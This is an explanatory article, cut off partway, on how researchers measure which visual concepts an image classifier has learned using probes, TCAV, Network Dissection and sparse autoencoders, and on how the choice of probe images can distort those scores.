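# Measuring which visual concepts a neural network has learned, as distinct from what its training data contain

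## What does it mean for a network to have learned a visual concept?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "dog" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from written descriptions of what a dog looks like. Developers collect a large set of labelled pictures, the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels mostly agree with the ones people supplied. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the network has learned, which is hard to see from outside, and one branch of this research looks for concepts. A concept is a property that some images share and that a person can name: a colour, a texture, a part, an object, or a broader category such as "animal".

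To measure a concept, researchers run the trained network on a set of labelled images, called the probe dataset, which is often quite different from the training data. They then compute a concept score, a number meant to measure how well the network has learned a concept such as "striped" or "dog". Some also arrange the concepts in a hierarchy, with "dog" under "animal". Every score depends on the probe images as well as the network, so a regularity in those images can affect the score and be mistaken for something the network has learned.

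### Layers, activity and directions

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer. The first layer receives the pixels of a picture, and the last produces a score for each possible label. The numbers that the picture produces in the layers between are called activations. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

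*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes, and then questions, the usual account, in which a network's successive layers respond to increasingly complex features. In a classifier of cats, dogs and cows, early layers would respond to colours and textures, middle layers to eyes, ears and fur, and the final layer to whole animals. On this account, the network learns to detect fur because it helps identify both cats and dogs, even though no label in the training data mentions fur.

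Testing that account requires reading the network's activity. A layer of 1,000 units gives 1,000 numbers for each picture, so each picture is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A photograph of a clean kitchen and one of the same kitchen dirty give two different points, and the step from the first to the second has a direction. If that direction is the same for many clean and dirty pairs, it stands for dirtiness, at least in that layer. Researchers often look for directions rather than single units because a single unit can respond to unrelated things (Räz mentions one that responds to both cats and cars).

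One way to find such a direction is with a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is a layer's activity instead of the picture. Someone labels images as striped or not striped, and the probe learns to predict the label by drawing a flat boundary between the two groups of points. The direction at right angles to the boundary is a concept activation vector, or CAV. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, points out that a probe can find only concepts for which someone has prepared good labels.

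A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, which holds more features than the layer has units:

$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Here $x$ is the activity for one picture, or for one patch of a picture as in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Each $d$ is a feature's direction in the dictionary, and each $z$ is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the $z$'s are zero. A person or another model then looks at the images that activate a feature most strongly and names it.

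The dictionary depends on the images used to build it as well as on the network. The dictionaries in *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025), for example, were learned from 600,000 activation vectors from COCO images, and a different image collection might have produced different features. Sharkey and colleagues describe an example from language models, in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat text had one.

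### Four claims in one sentence

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, complains that machine-learning researchers are vague about what it means for a network to represent a learned concept, and so give nobody a hypothesis to test. A sentence like "the network has learned 'striped'" can assert any of these:

- The training data contain the concept. Some of the images are striped, whether or not a label mentions it.
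- The concept is encoded in the network. A suitable reader, such as a linear probe, can recover it from the internal activity.
- Training put it there. The same reader would do worse on a network of the same design with random weights.
- The network uses it. Altering the concept's trace in the activity changes the output.

A network can fail to encode a property that half its training images share, if the property doesn't help predict the labels. It can also encode a property that it never had to learn. For example, the average redness of a picture is a weighted sum of its pixel values, so a linear probe can recover it from the raw pixels without a network. Finding it in some layer is therefore no evidence that the network learned it.

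A network can also encode a concept without using it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activity that has no causal connection to the output, and they would treat a successful probe as a hypothesis to confirm by intervening on that activity. Under Freiesleben's definition, which excludes concepts that are encoded but not used, part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

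Even the modest claim that a network encodes a concept must specify which kinds of image it covers. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested ten concepts in 46 vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector for other programs to use. One concept was the change from two to three, shown in handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and patterns of dots. Within one kind of image, they paired each "two" with a similar "three", averaged the vector differences across pairs, and checked whether the average pointed the same way as differences they had held out. Across all ten concepts, the average direction agreed with the held-out differences better than chance in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. When they tested a direction from one kind of image on another, such as a direction from digits on fingers, it beat chance in only 52.2% of 13,984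 tests. That rate varied widely by concept. It was 99.3% for dog to horse, where the images differed in style, and 18.3% for dry to wet.

A researcher who probed only with digits might report that a network encodes "three" after finding only a direction for the written shapes of 2 and 3. Alignment can also be clearly above chance but far from perfect. In one network trained with labels, the alignment among handwritten digits was clearly above chance at 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

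### Red fire engines and white lorries

A perfect score can leave open what a network has learned. In an invented example, the training set has 100 photographs of red fire engines and 100 of white lorries. One network has a single unit that switches on if the vehicle is red, and it then outputs "fire engine". Another has a single unit that switches on for the ladder and bodywork of a fire engine. Both networks classify all 200 photographs correctly. If they are then shown 50 white fire engines, the first labels them lorries and the second labels them fire engines.

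| Images | Colour detector correct | Shape detector correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 red fire engines | 100% | 100% |
| 100 white lorries | 100% | 100% |
| 50 white fire engines | 0% | 100% |

No score computed on the original 200 images can distinguish the two networks, because their units are in the same state and their outputs agree on every image. Probing inside the networks does not help either. A probe for "red" and a probe for "shaped like a fire engine" each need labels showing which images have that property, and on these 200 images the two sets of labels are identical. Each network therefore scores 100% for both concepts, although one encodes only colour and the other only shape.

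Two real networks would differ somewhere even on the original images, because each has many units with graded activity. But the labels "red" and "fire engine" would still apply to the same images, so a researcher who found a good direction could not tell from those labels which name to give it. Finer labels, such as the exact shade of red, might help.

Including the white fire engines in the test exposes the difference, but the colour detector's score then depends on how many there are. With 50 among 250 images, it gets 200 right, or 80%. With five among 205, the same detector scores 97.6%.

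Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, uses the term "functional concept proxy" for something inside a network that plays the causal role of a concept on one set of tasks but fails to play it on some task outside that set. The colour detector uses redness as such a proxy for "fire engine", and it works perfectly on the original 200 photographs. The shape detector may also have only a proxy, which would be revealed only by a picture that nobody has tried yet.

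Networks do take shortcuts of this kind. Sharkey and colleagues mention classifiers that recognise a species of fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding it. Freiesleben recounts how Kim and colleagues used concept activation vectors and found that colours, including red, mattered to a classifier's recognition of fire engines. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) comes closest to the invented case. It describes three models that gave identical answers on most training and validation images but, judging by heat maps of the regions that mattered to each, relied on different visual clues. Such differences can also arise without anyone engineering them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training, was enough to produce image classifiers with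 substantially different accuracy on corrupted pictures. The effect persisted in models with more parameters and more training data.

Two hundred photographs in which colour and shape always vary together are an extreme case, however. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar test sets and finds that, for several kinds of unfamiliar image, accuracy on one rises with accuracy on the other. There are clear exceptions, but high accuracy on familiar images is usually some evidence of high accuracy on new ones. It does not show which concepts a network has learned, because two networks can reach the same accuracy through different concepts.

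### Why examples do not fix a concept

A better set of examples would have separated the two detectors, but Räz argues that better examples can only partly solve the problem. He starts from Frege's distinction between a concept's extension, which is the set of things that fall under it, and its meaning. The extension of "cat" is all cats, while its meaning includes that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. Every method Räz reviews requires a person to specify or recognise a concept through a limited set of instances. These instances are only part of the concept's extension, and many concepts can share them, so they do not determine which concept is meant. Räz concludes that the methods are unreliable.

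The argument goes back to Quine. As *Concept Alignment* (2024) retells it, a linguist tries to work out what a speaker of an unknown language means by "gavagai". It could mean "rabbit", "stage in the life of a rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", all of which fit everything the linguist could ever observe. In Räz's visual counterpart, a network that responds to pictures of aeroplanes may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane.

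Automatic naming has a further problem, which Räz takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Software that picks the best-fitting concept from a fixed list may well return a name even when the right concept isn't on the list, and that name is only the best of a bad lot. Concept activation vectors avoid the fixed list because the researcher can collect examples of anything, but the vector's meaning then depends on those examples. In Freiesleben's example, if basketballs are the only orange objects in the example set, the vector for "basketball" may be a vector for "orange" instead.

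There is experimental evidence that the choice of examples can determine what people name a direction. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which people looked at the texts that most strongly activated a given direction and described what the texts had in common. Their descriptions of the same direction changed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from.

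The strength of the argument depends on which rival concepts are considered. No experiment could decide between a rabbit and an undetached rabbit part, for a network or for a human speaker, and if that were the whole objection, it would apply equally to everything people say to one another. But fifty photographs are enough to distinguish red from fire-engine-shaped. Most of the confusions that would make a concept score misleading seem resolvable in the same way, provided that someone thinks of the rival concept and can get the pictures.

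*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a less ambitious position, again from van Fraassen, in which researchers may use SAE features for prediction and control without claiming that these are the model's real concepts. This is reasonable as long as the predictions hold, but the colour detector's predictions fail for white fire engines.

Räz proposes two partial remedies. The first is to apply several methods with different weaknesses and to trust a concept more when they agree. He suggests pairing concept activation vectors with feature visualisation, in which an algorithm builds an image from scratch that maximises a unit's activity. The pairing suits the fire-engine case because feature visualisation does not use the 200 photographs, so for the colour detector it would presumably produce something red with no ladder. Two methods that both relied on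 those photographs would agree even if both were wrong. Räz grants that a combination is only as good as the methods in it.

His other remedy is synthetic datasets, whose makers control and label the parts and textures as well as the objects. A 3D renderer can make the fire engine white. Two yes-or-no properties have four combinations. The original training set contained two of them, and a renderer can supply the rest. Ten such properties have 1,024 combinations, and the makers also have to choose which ten to use. Räz therefore names a principled system for labelling the intermediate concepts as one of the main challenges.

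### What an auditor needs to know

Developers and regulators want to predict what an AI system will do in untested situations. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the main purposes of interpretability, because no finite set of behavioural tests can reveal everything a model might do. Suppose an auditor examines the colour detector with the original 200 photographs and reports that it has learned the shape of a fire engine. The auditor would have reported the same about the shape detector, because the finding describes the photographs, so it doesn't help predict what either network will do with a white fire engine.

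Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that the same gap is central to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Most current alignment methods, they argue, work by shaping the training data. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves on new inputs. Researchers don't understand well how data shape this structure, and two networks that perform equally well on the training data can compute their outputs in essentially different ways.

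They also use singular learning theory, a mathematical treatment of Bayesian learning, to give a reason to expect the wrong kind of structure in some cases. In this theory, a simple solution can be favoured over a complex one that fits the data slightly better, until there are enough data. Suppose the fire-engine training set included a couple of white fire engines. The shape detector would now fit it better than the colour detector, but if colour is the simpler rule, the theory allows the colour detector to be favoured while the set is small. The result concerns Bayesian inference, not the algorithm that trains real networks, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment, on small transformers learning a regression task, in which ordinary training did approach the simpler solution first.

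An auditor does not always need a full causal account. Sharkey and colleagues think that even shallow, correlational readings could serve as an alarm, because they would still flag a mechanism that causes deception, even if they could not distinguish that mechanism from a feature that only recognises deception. This works only if the reading changes when the model changes. Readings taken with the original photographs would not meet this condition, because the colour detector and the shape detector would set off the same alarms.

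## How are concepts scored with photographs?

The simplest way to score a concept is to count a classifier's correct answers, but this works only when the concept is one of the classifier's labels or a group of them. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs widely used to train classifiers, has 1,000 classes. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) counts 117 dog breeds among them, so anyone scoring "dog" has to decide whether "foxhound" is a correct answer for a beagle. Suppose a network classifies 100 photographs of dogs and names the right breed for 70, another breed for 25, and something other than a dog for 5. Its accuracy is 70% if only the right breed counts as correct and 95% if any breed does.

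The test also needs photographs without dogs, because a network that answered "beagle" to everything would score 100% on the dog photographs. If the network gives a dog label to 95 of 100 photographs with dogs and 20 of 100 without, it is right about 175 of the 200, or 87.5%. This method can't score "striped", because no label corresponds to it, and it doesn't show how the network reached its answers. The other main scores use the network's internal activity instead.

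### Linear probes

A linear probe is scored on how accurately it identifies which photographs contain a concept, using only a layer's activity. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues credit the idea to Alain and Bengio, who used probes to predict class labels from the activity of successive layers in a network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) replaced the classes with concepts.

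Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested ResNet50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, on 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars. For each kind, they took 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it, and recorded the activity $z$ of one late layer for each photograph. They then fitted a probe, with weights $v$ and an offset $b$, so that $v \cdot z + b$ was positive for photographs with the object and negative for the others. They applied the probe to 200 new photographs, half of which showed the object. The probes were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

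### Network Dissection

A probe draws on a whole layer at once. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored single units instead, and checked where in a picture each unit was active. In the networks they studied, a unit produces a coarse grid of numbers for each picture, called its activation map, with one number per region. Their probe dataset, Broden, combines five earlier collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. For most of these, Broden has a mask, which marks the exact pixels that show the concept. The method has three steps:

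1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the labelled picture, and keep the regions above that level.
3. Compare these active regions with the concept's mask.

The comparison uses intersection over union, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the mask for "horse" covers 200 pixels, the active region covers 150, and they share 50. The union is 200 + 150 − 50 = 300 pixels, so the score is 50/300, or 0.17. For a whole dataset, the method adds up the intersections and the unions separately before dividing:

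$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum \text{pixels in both regions}}{\sum \text{pixels in at least one region}}$$

If a second picture has a 100-pixel horse and the unit stays inactive, the score falls to 50/400, or 0.125.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, they keep the one with the highest score. This threshold is so low that two 100-pixel regions sharing only 8 pixels exceed it, with a score of 8/192, or about 0.042. A "horse detector" can therefore be active mostly outside horses. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

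The area that a concept covers in the photographs also limits its score. Suppose every picture has labels for the relevant kind of concept, and "sky" covers 20% of all pixels. A unit's active region is defined to cover about 0.5% of them. Even if that region lies entirely within the sky, the score is at most 0.5/20, or 0.025, which is too low for any unit in any network to count as a sky detector. If the sky covered 5% of the pixels, the same unit could reach 0.1.

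To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people whether a given phrase described the regions that most activated a unit. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had too few suitable names for low-level colours and textures. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets a low score even if it responds consistently.

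A low score doesn't show that a layer lacks a concept, either. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activity of a layer with 256 units, which mixes the units without losing information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A linear probe could do exactly as well after the rotation as before, since its weights can be rotated to match. Network Dissection thus measures whether a concept lines up with a single unit. The same procedure can also label any other direction in a layer, as Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) do in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*.

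Scores from one probe dataset can still reveal differences between networks. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network that had learned to colour black-and-white pictures. They used Broden for every network, so the photographs alone can't explain why this one had so few.

### TCAV

Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to connect a concept with a class, such as "striped" with "zebra". The researcher collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then uses the two sets to fit a concept activation vector, $v$, in some layer of the network. Thirty images from a search engine were enough for some of Kim and colleagues' experiments.

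The next step uses photographs of zebras. For each one, the researcher calculates whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise or fall if the layer's activity moved a tiny step along $v$. This rate of change is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activity for photograph $x$, and $h$ is the part of the network that turns this activity into a score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If the zebra score would rise for 80 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so 80 barely perceptible rises give the same result as 80 large ones.

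A classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of images, even random ones, so it always produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random photographs each time. They accept the concept only if a statistical test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. This guards against meaningless vectors, but less well against vectors that represent the wrong concept, because the photographs of striped things stay the same. If those photographs all share a background, the vector may represent that background in every run, and the scores will be stable.

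Kim and colleagues also suggest looking at which images lie furthest along a vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, possibly because the example photographs used for "CEO" showed suits. Sorting can reveal a bias in the examples if a person recognises it.

TCAV can give sensible results on real photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moving along the dog direction raised the class score about 70% of the time for dog breeds and roughly 50% of the time for most other classes. But several late layers showed no clear rise for dogs. Taking a tiny step is also a limited test of whether the network uses a concept, and Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that the direction that best detects a concept is not necessarily the right one to move along.

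### Training photographs and held-out photographs

A probing experiment has two training sets, one for the network and one for the probe, and a score on either can mislead. A network may do well on its own training photographs because it has memorised their labels, and in the extreme case it could have learned nothing that applies to a new photograph. A probe run on the same photographs might then read out the stored labels. Scoring the network on photographs it did not train on avoids this problem.

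The probe's training photographs are even less informative. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiment, the probes classified every training photograph correctly for all 148 objects. If three points on a sheet of paper don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate the red points from the blue ones however they are coloured. In the same way, a flat boundary in a 99-dimensional space can separate 100 points however they are labelled, barring special alignments. The probes had 100 training photographs and a layer with far more than 99 numbers, so they could have scored perfectly even with random labels.

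A probe that had only memorised labels would be right about half the time on held-out photographs. The average was 81%, so the probes had learned something that carries over to new photographs from the same collection. That could still be a shared background. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs with a horse show a pasture, and so do 10 of 100 without one. A probe that detects only pasture is right about 180 of the 200, or 90%. Testing on held-out photographs doesn't reveal this problem if they have pastures in the same proportions.

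Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can score using such regularities by building what they call false-positive CAVs. They first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", ran it on more photographs without horses, and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as having one. They then trained a second probe to separate these 50 photographs from ordinary photographs without horses. The second probe's training included no photographs labelled as having a horse, yet across the 148 objects such probes averaged 74% on the held-out test, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

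The two vectors for each object were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the similarity arises because the first probe chose the second one's examples. The 74% is harder to explain this way, but it may not all come from backgrounds. A probe for "horse" might mistake a cow for a horse because both have legs and a coat. The experiment does show that a probe can score nearly as well as usual without any labelled examples of its concept.

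Accuracy can't reveal this problem, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other measures. One, "hard accuracy", replaces the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images that don't contain the concept. The pasture probe would then do no better than guessing. Another, the segmentation score, divides the evidence for a concept among the regions of a picture and measures how much of the positive evidence lies within the object's outline. They also compare several ways of finding a concept's direction, including fitting it to the outlines. Some versions ignore position by adding up each feature's activity over the whole picture.

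| How the direction was found | Accuracy, original backgrounds | Accuracy, replaced backgrounds | Positive evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary probe, ignoring position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Fit to object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Fit to object outlines, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary probe was only five points better than guessing. The fit to outlines dropped much less, but it started from a lower score. Some of the drop may come from the pasting, since an object cut out and placed on a random image looks unlike anything in the probe's training set. The baseline for the last column is the share of the picture that the object fills. If an object fills 16% of a picture, evidence spread evenly over the picture would put 16% inside it.

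The third measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether a vector responds to changes that leave the concept in place. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues flip a photograph, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background, and record the change in activity, $\Delta z$. For a vector $v$ of length 1, the score is

$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z|}{\lVert \Delta z \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that none of the change lies along the concept's direction. The ordinary probe scored 0.989 for flips and 0.938 for new backgrounds. A random direction would also score close to 1, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is almost at right angles to nearly any change. The measure is still useful for comparing vectors that already detect the concept.

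Pictures of what a vector responds to can also help. Ordinary probes for "car" responded to roads and vegetation. Probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that this served as a check for sky.

### The same network with different photographs

Held-out photographs usually come from the same collection as those used to train the probe. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) changed the collection but kept the same network, a ResNet18 trained on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They analysed the network with two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

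One way to score concepts is to fit a weighted sum of them that reproduces the network's predictions. For the class "hockey arena", the concepts with the largest weights included grandstand, goal and ice rink when the ADE20k dataset was used, but were plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", dog was an important concept with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Part of the difference arises because the method can choose only among the concepts labelled in the dataset.

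Network Dissection gave similarly unstable results. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units with both datasets, and 60 received very different names. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Another changed only from "plant" to "potted plant". When they scored units for the concept that the other dataset had suggested, the result was usually below the 0.04 cutoff, which suggests that most of these units were not detecting both concepts.

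Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts in each dataset, ADE20k and Pascal. Given two photographs from the same dataset, one with the concept and one without, the vectors ranked the one with the concept higher 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. The researchers suspect that differences between the datasets' photographs caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

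The similarity figure is weaker evidence than the changed names, because many different boundaries can separate the same photographs in a layer with many dimensions, and even two samples from one dataset may give rather different vectors. Comparing vectors from two halves of ADE20k would show how much they differ through sampling alone. The changed names are damaging because someone who reads that a unit detects horses will take this as a fact about the network. The network was identical in both analyses, so the change must have come from the photographs and their labels. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method on only one network, and about half the units kept the same or a similar name.

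They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, which makes the scores more likely to describe how the network behaves on familiar images. But such a dataset also preserves the coincidences in the training images, so it would not help with the red fire engines.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether the concepts used to explain a network's output are simple enough for that purpose. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network detects the bed first and infers the bedroom from it, which would be odd if beds were harder to recognise than bedrooms. They trained linear models to predict the concepts from another network's activity and scored each model by its average precision, which is high if the photographs that show a concept come at the top of the model's ranking. After an adjustment for how common each concept or class is, the median score was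 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was wider in a collection of bird photographs, at 2.3% for concepts such as colours and shapes of body parts and 65.9% for species.

The class "bathroom", for instance, scored 43.3%. One method explained it using the concepts toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%), all of which were harder to predict than the class. The network may have recognised bathrooms in some other way, and these objects may just tend to appear in them.

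The comparison favours the classes, however. The scene classifier learned them directly from the large Places365 collection, while each concept was predicted by a linear model trained on another network's features, using only the examples in Broden. Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the test with features from a network trained on Places365 and found no significant difference. But a concept can also score low because it is small in the picture or has few good labels, so a low score is a reason to doubt an explanation but doesn't prove that the network failed to learn the concept.

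### One concept, several vectors

Even with a fixed network and a fixed set of photographs, a vector can match the concept it is named after less well than the name suggests. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three reasons for this, partly with Elements, an artificial dataset. Its pictures contain simple shapes whose colour, texture and position the researchers control.

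Vectors for the same concept in different layers are not equivalent. Many networks pass each number through a function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Adding 2 to a unit at 1 raises its output from 1 to 3, but adding 2 to a unit at −5 leaves its output at zero. Adding the same vector in one layer therefore affects the next layer differently depending on the picture, and no single direction in the next layer can match that effect for all pictures.

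A concept's TCAV score can change with the layer tested, so a result from one layer may not hold in others. In one Elements network, probes could detect shapes in every layer with more than 93% accuracy, yet the TCAV scores for "cross" suggested a positive influence on one class in one layer and a negative influence on the same class in another. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, scores from a late layer suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while scores from earlier layers suggested no effect.

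Vectors can also mix concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, every red shape was a triangle, and in the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost identical. The vector for "red" also tended to point away from those for "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

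In the second version, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", though colour is irrelevant to that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in its test set, so it probably wasn't relying on red. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the score to the overlap between the vectors. The overlap could have come from the network, or from the probe images if their red examples were all triangles too. One could test this by refitting the vectors for the same network with red squares and circles among the examples.

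A vector may also represent a concept only in part of the image. When the example images had stripes only on the left, the vector had almost no weight elsewhere. Nicolson and colleagues used such vectors to test a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". Vectors for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors.

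They still accept concept vectors, but advise researchers to compute them in several layers, compare those of related concepts, and map where in the picture each vector has its weight. In a skin cancer classifier, for example, such a map could show whether the vector for "ruler" depends on where the ruler lies in the photograph.

### Checking sparse autoencoder features against annotations

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features do not come with names. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared them with labels that people had already given to photographs. The photographs came from CUB, which shows birds and labels 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, which shows everyday scenes and labels 80 kinds of object. The SAEs were trained on the activity of two widely used vision models, CLIP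 and DINOv2.

They treated each feature as either on or off in each photograph and measured its match with a label by the $F_1$ score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{photographs with both}}{\text{photographs with the feature on} + \text{photographs with the label}}$$

If a feature is on in 100 photographs, 80 photographs have the label "striped breast", and 60 have both, the score is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80), or 0.67. A single concept may be split across several features, so Klotz and colleagues also matched each label with groups of up to three features. They chose the feature that fitted best, set aside the photographs it covered, and looked for another feature to cover the rest. The groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did.

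Even so, the SAE features matched the annotated concepts much less closely than linear probes did on the same activity. The vision models therefore encoded more about those concepts than the SAEs separated into features. A poor match is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a concept, because the SAE may have failed to isolate it.

A good match can also be partly due to chance. A larger dictionary offers more features to choose from, and Klotz and colleagues found that the best matches improved with size even for an SAE with random weights. They subtract this random baseline from their scores. After this correction, some SAEs on the bird photographs scored best with only 256 or 512 features. In others, the match kept improving with size while the features responded worse to deliberately edited images.

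Labelling takes work, and many researchers judge SAEs by measures that don't need labels. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether such measures agree across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and photograph collection. The measures included how well an SAE reconstructs the vision model's original activity and how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. They also adapted a measure from work on language models. In their version, a language model reads captions for patches of a few photographs, guesses what a feature responds to, and then predicts the feature's activity in other photographs from that guess. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

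All the SAEs reconstructed the activity well, accounting for at least 89% of its variation, but their average prediction scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The prediction and image-similarity scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure, so an SAE may do well on one measure and poorly on another. The scores alone don't show which measure is closer to human understanding.

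Chiaburu and colleagues checked the prediction score against human judgement by surveying 16 people about two features, which the language model had named "branches" and "water". Across the 14 usable images, the model's scores and people's had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This gives the method some support, but the estimate is imprecise. A low score could also be due to captions that omit the relevant detail rather than to the feature itself.

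Human annotations give a more reliable standard, but Klotz and colleagues' examples show problems with scoring against them. One group of features matched to "orange upperparts" picked out only orange birds, but three of the top four had the colour on their underparts, so they counted as errors. Nothing usable matched "purple underparts", which very few of the birds have. For "sports ball", the four photographs that most activated the matched feature were all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. The feature may represent tennis more than balls, and testing it on photographs of footballs and empty tennis courts would help to check this.

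## What do generated images add to a concept score?

A text-to-image model, which turns a written description into a picture, can make in minutes images that could take a long time to find as photographs, such as 50 white fire engines or a horse in a kitchen. The pictures are also new, so the classifier can't have memorised their labels. But the score now depends on a second neural network, the generator. If the classifier fails to recognise a generated horse, the picture may not show a horse.

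The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write prompts for the concept, or descriptions of whole scenes.
2. Generate a set of images.
3. Ask people which images show the concept, without telling them the classifier's answers.
4. Run the classifier, or a probe on one of its layers, on the images.
5. Compare the score with those for training photographs and held-out photographs.

The gap between the first two kinds of photograph roughly indicates how much the classifier has memorised. The gap between held-out photographs and generated images is harder to interpret, because the two sets can differ in many ways, including those introduced by the prompt. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used one prompt template to request close-ups of textures and another to request a realistic photo of each object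 "in its natural setting". The object template is a sensible way to get realistic pictures, but it would put most horses in fields, so a horse probe that actually detects pasture would do as well on the generated images as on photographs.

### Separating concepts that occur together

A prompt can also ask for an unusual setting or colour. In the invented example of the red fire engines and white lorries, a researcher could generate 50 images of each of the four combinations of colour and vehicle. Suppose that a network gives these answers:

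| Generated images | Network answers "fire engine" |
|---|---|
| Red fire engines | 96% |
| White fire engines | 60% |
| Red lorries | 30% |
| White lorries | 2% |

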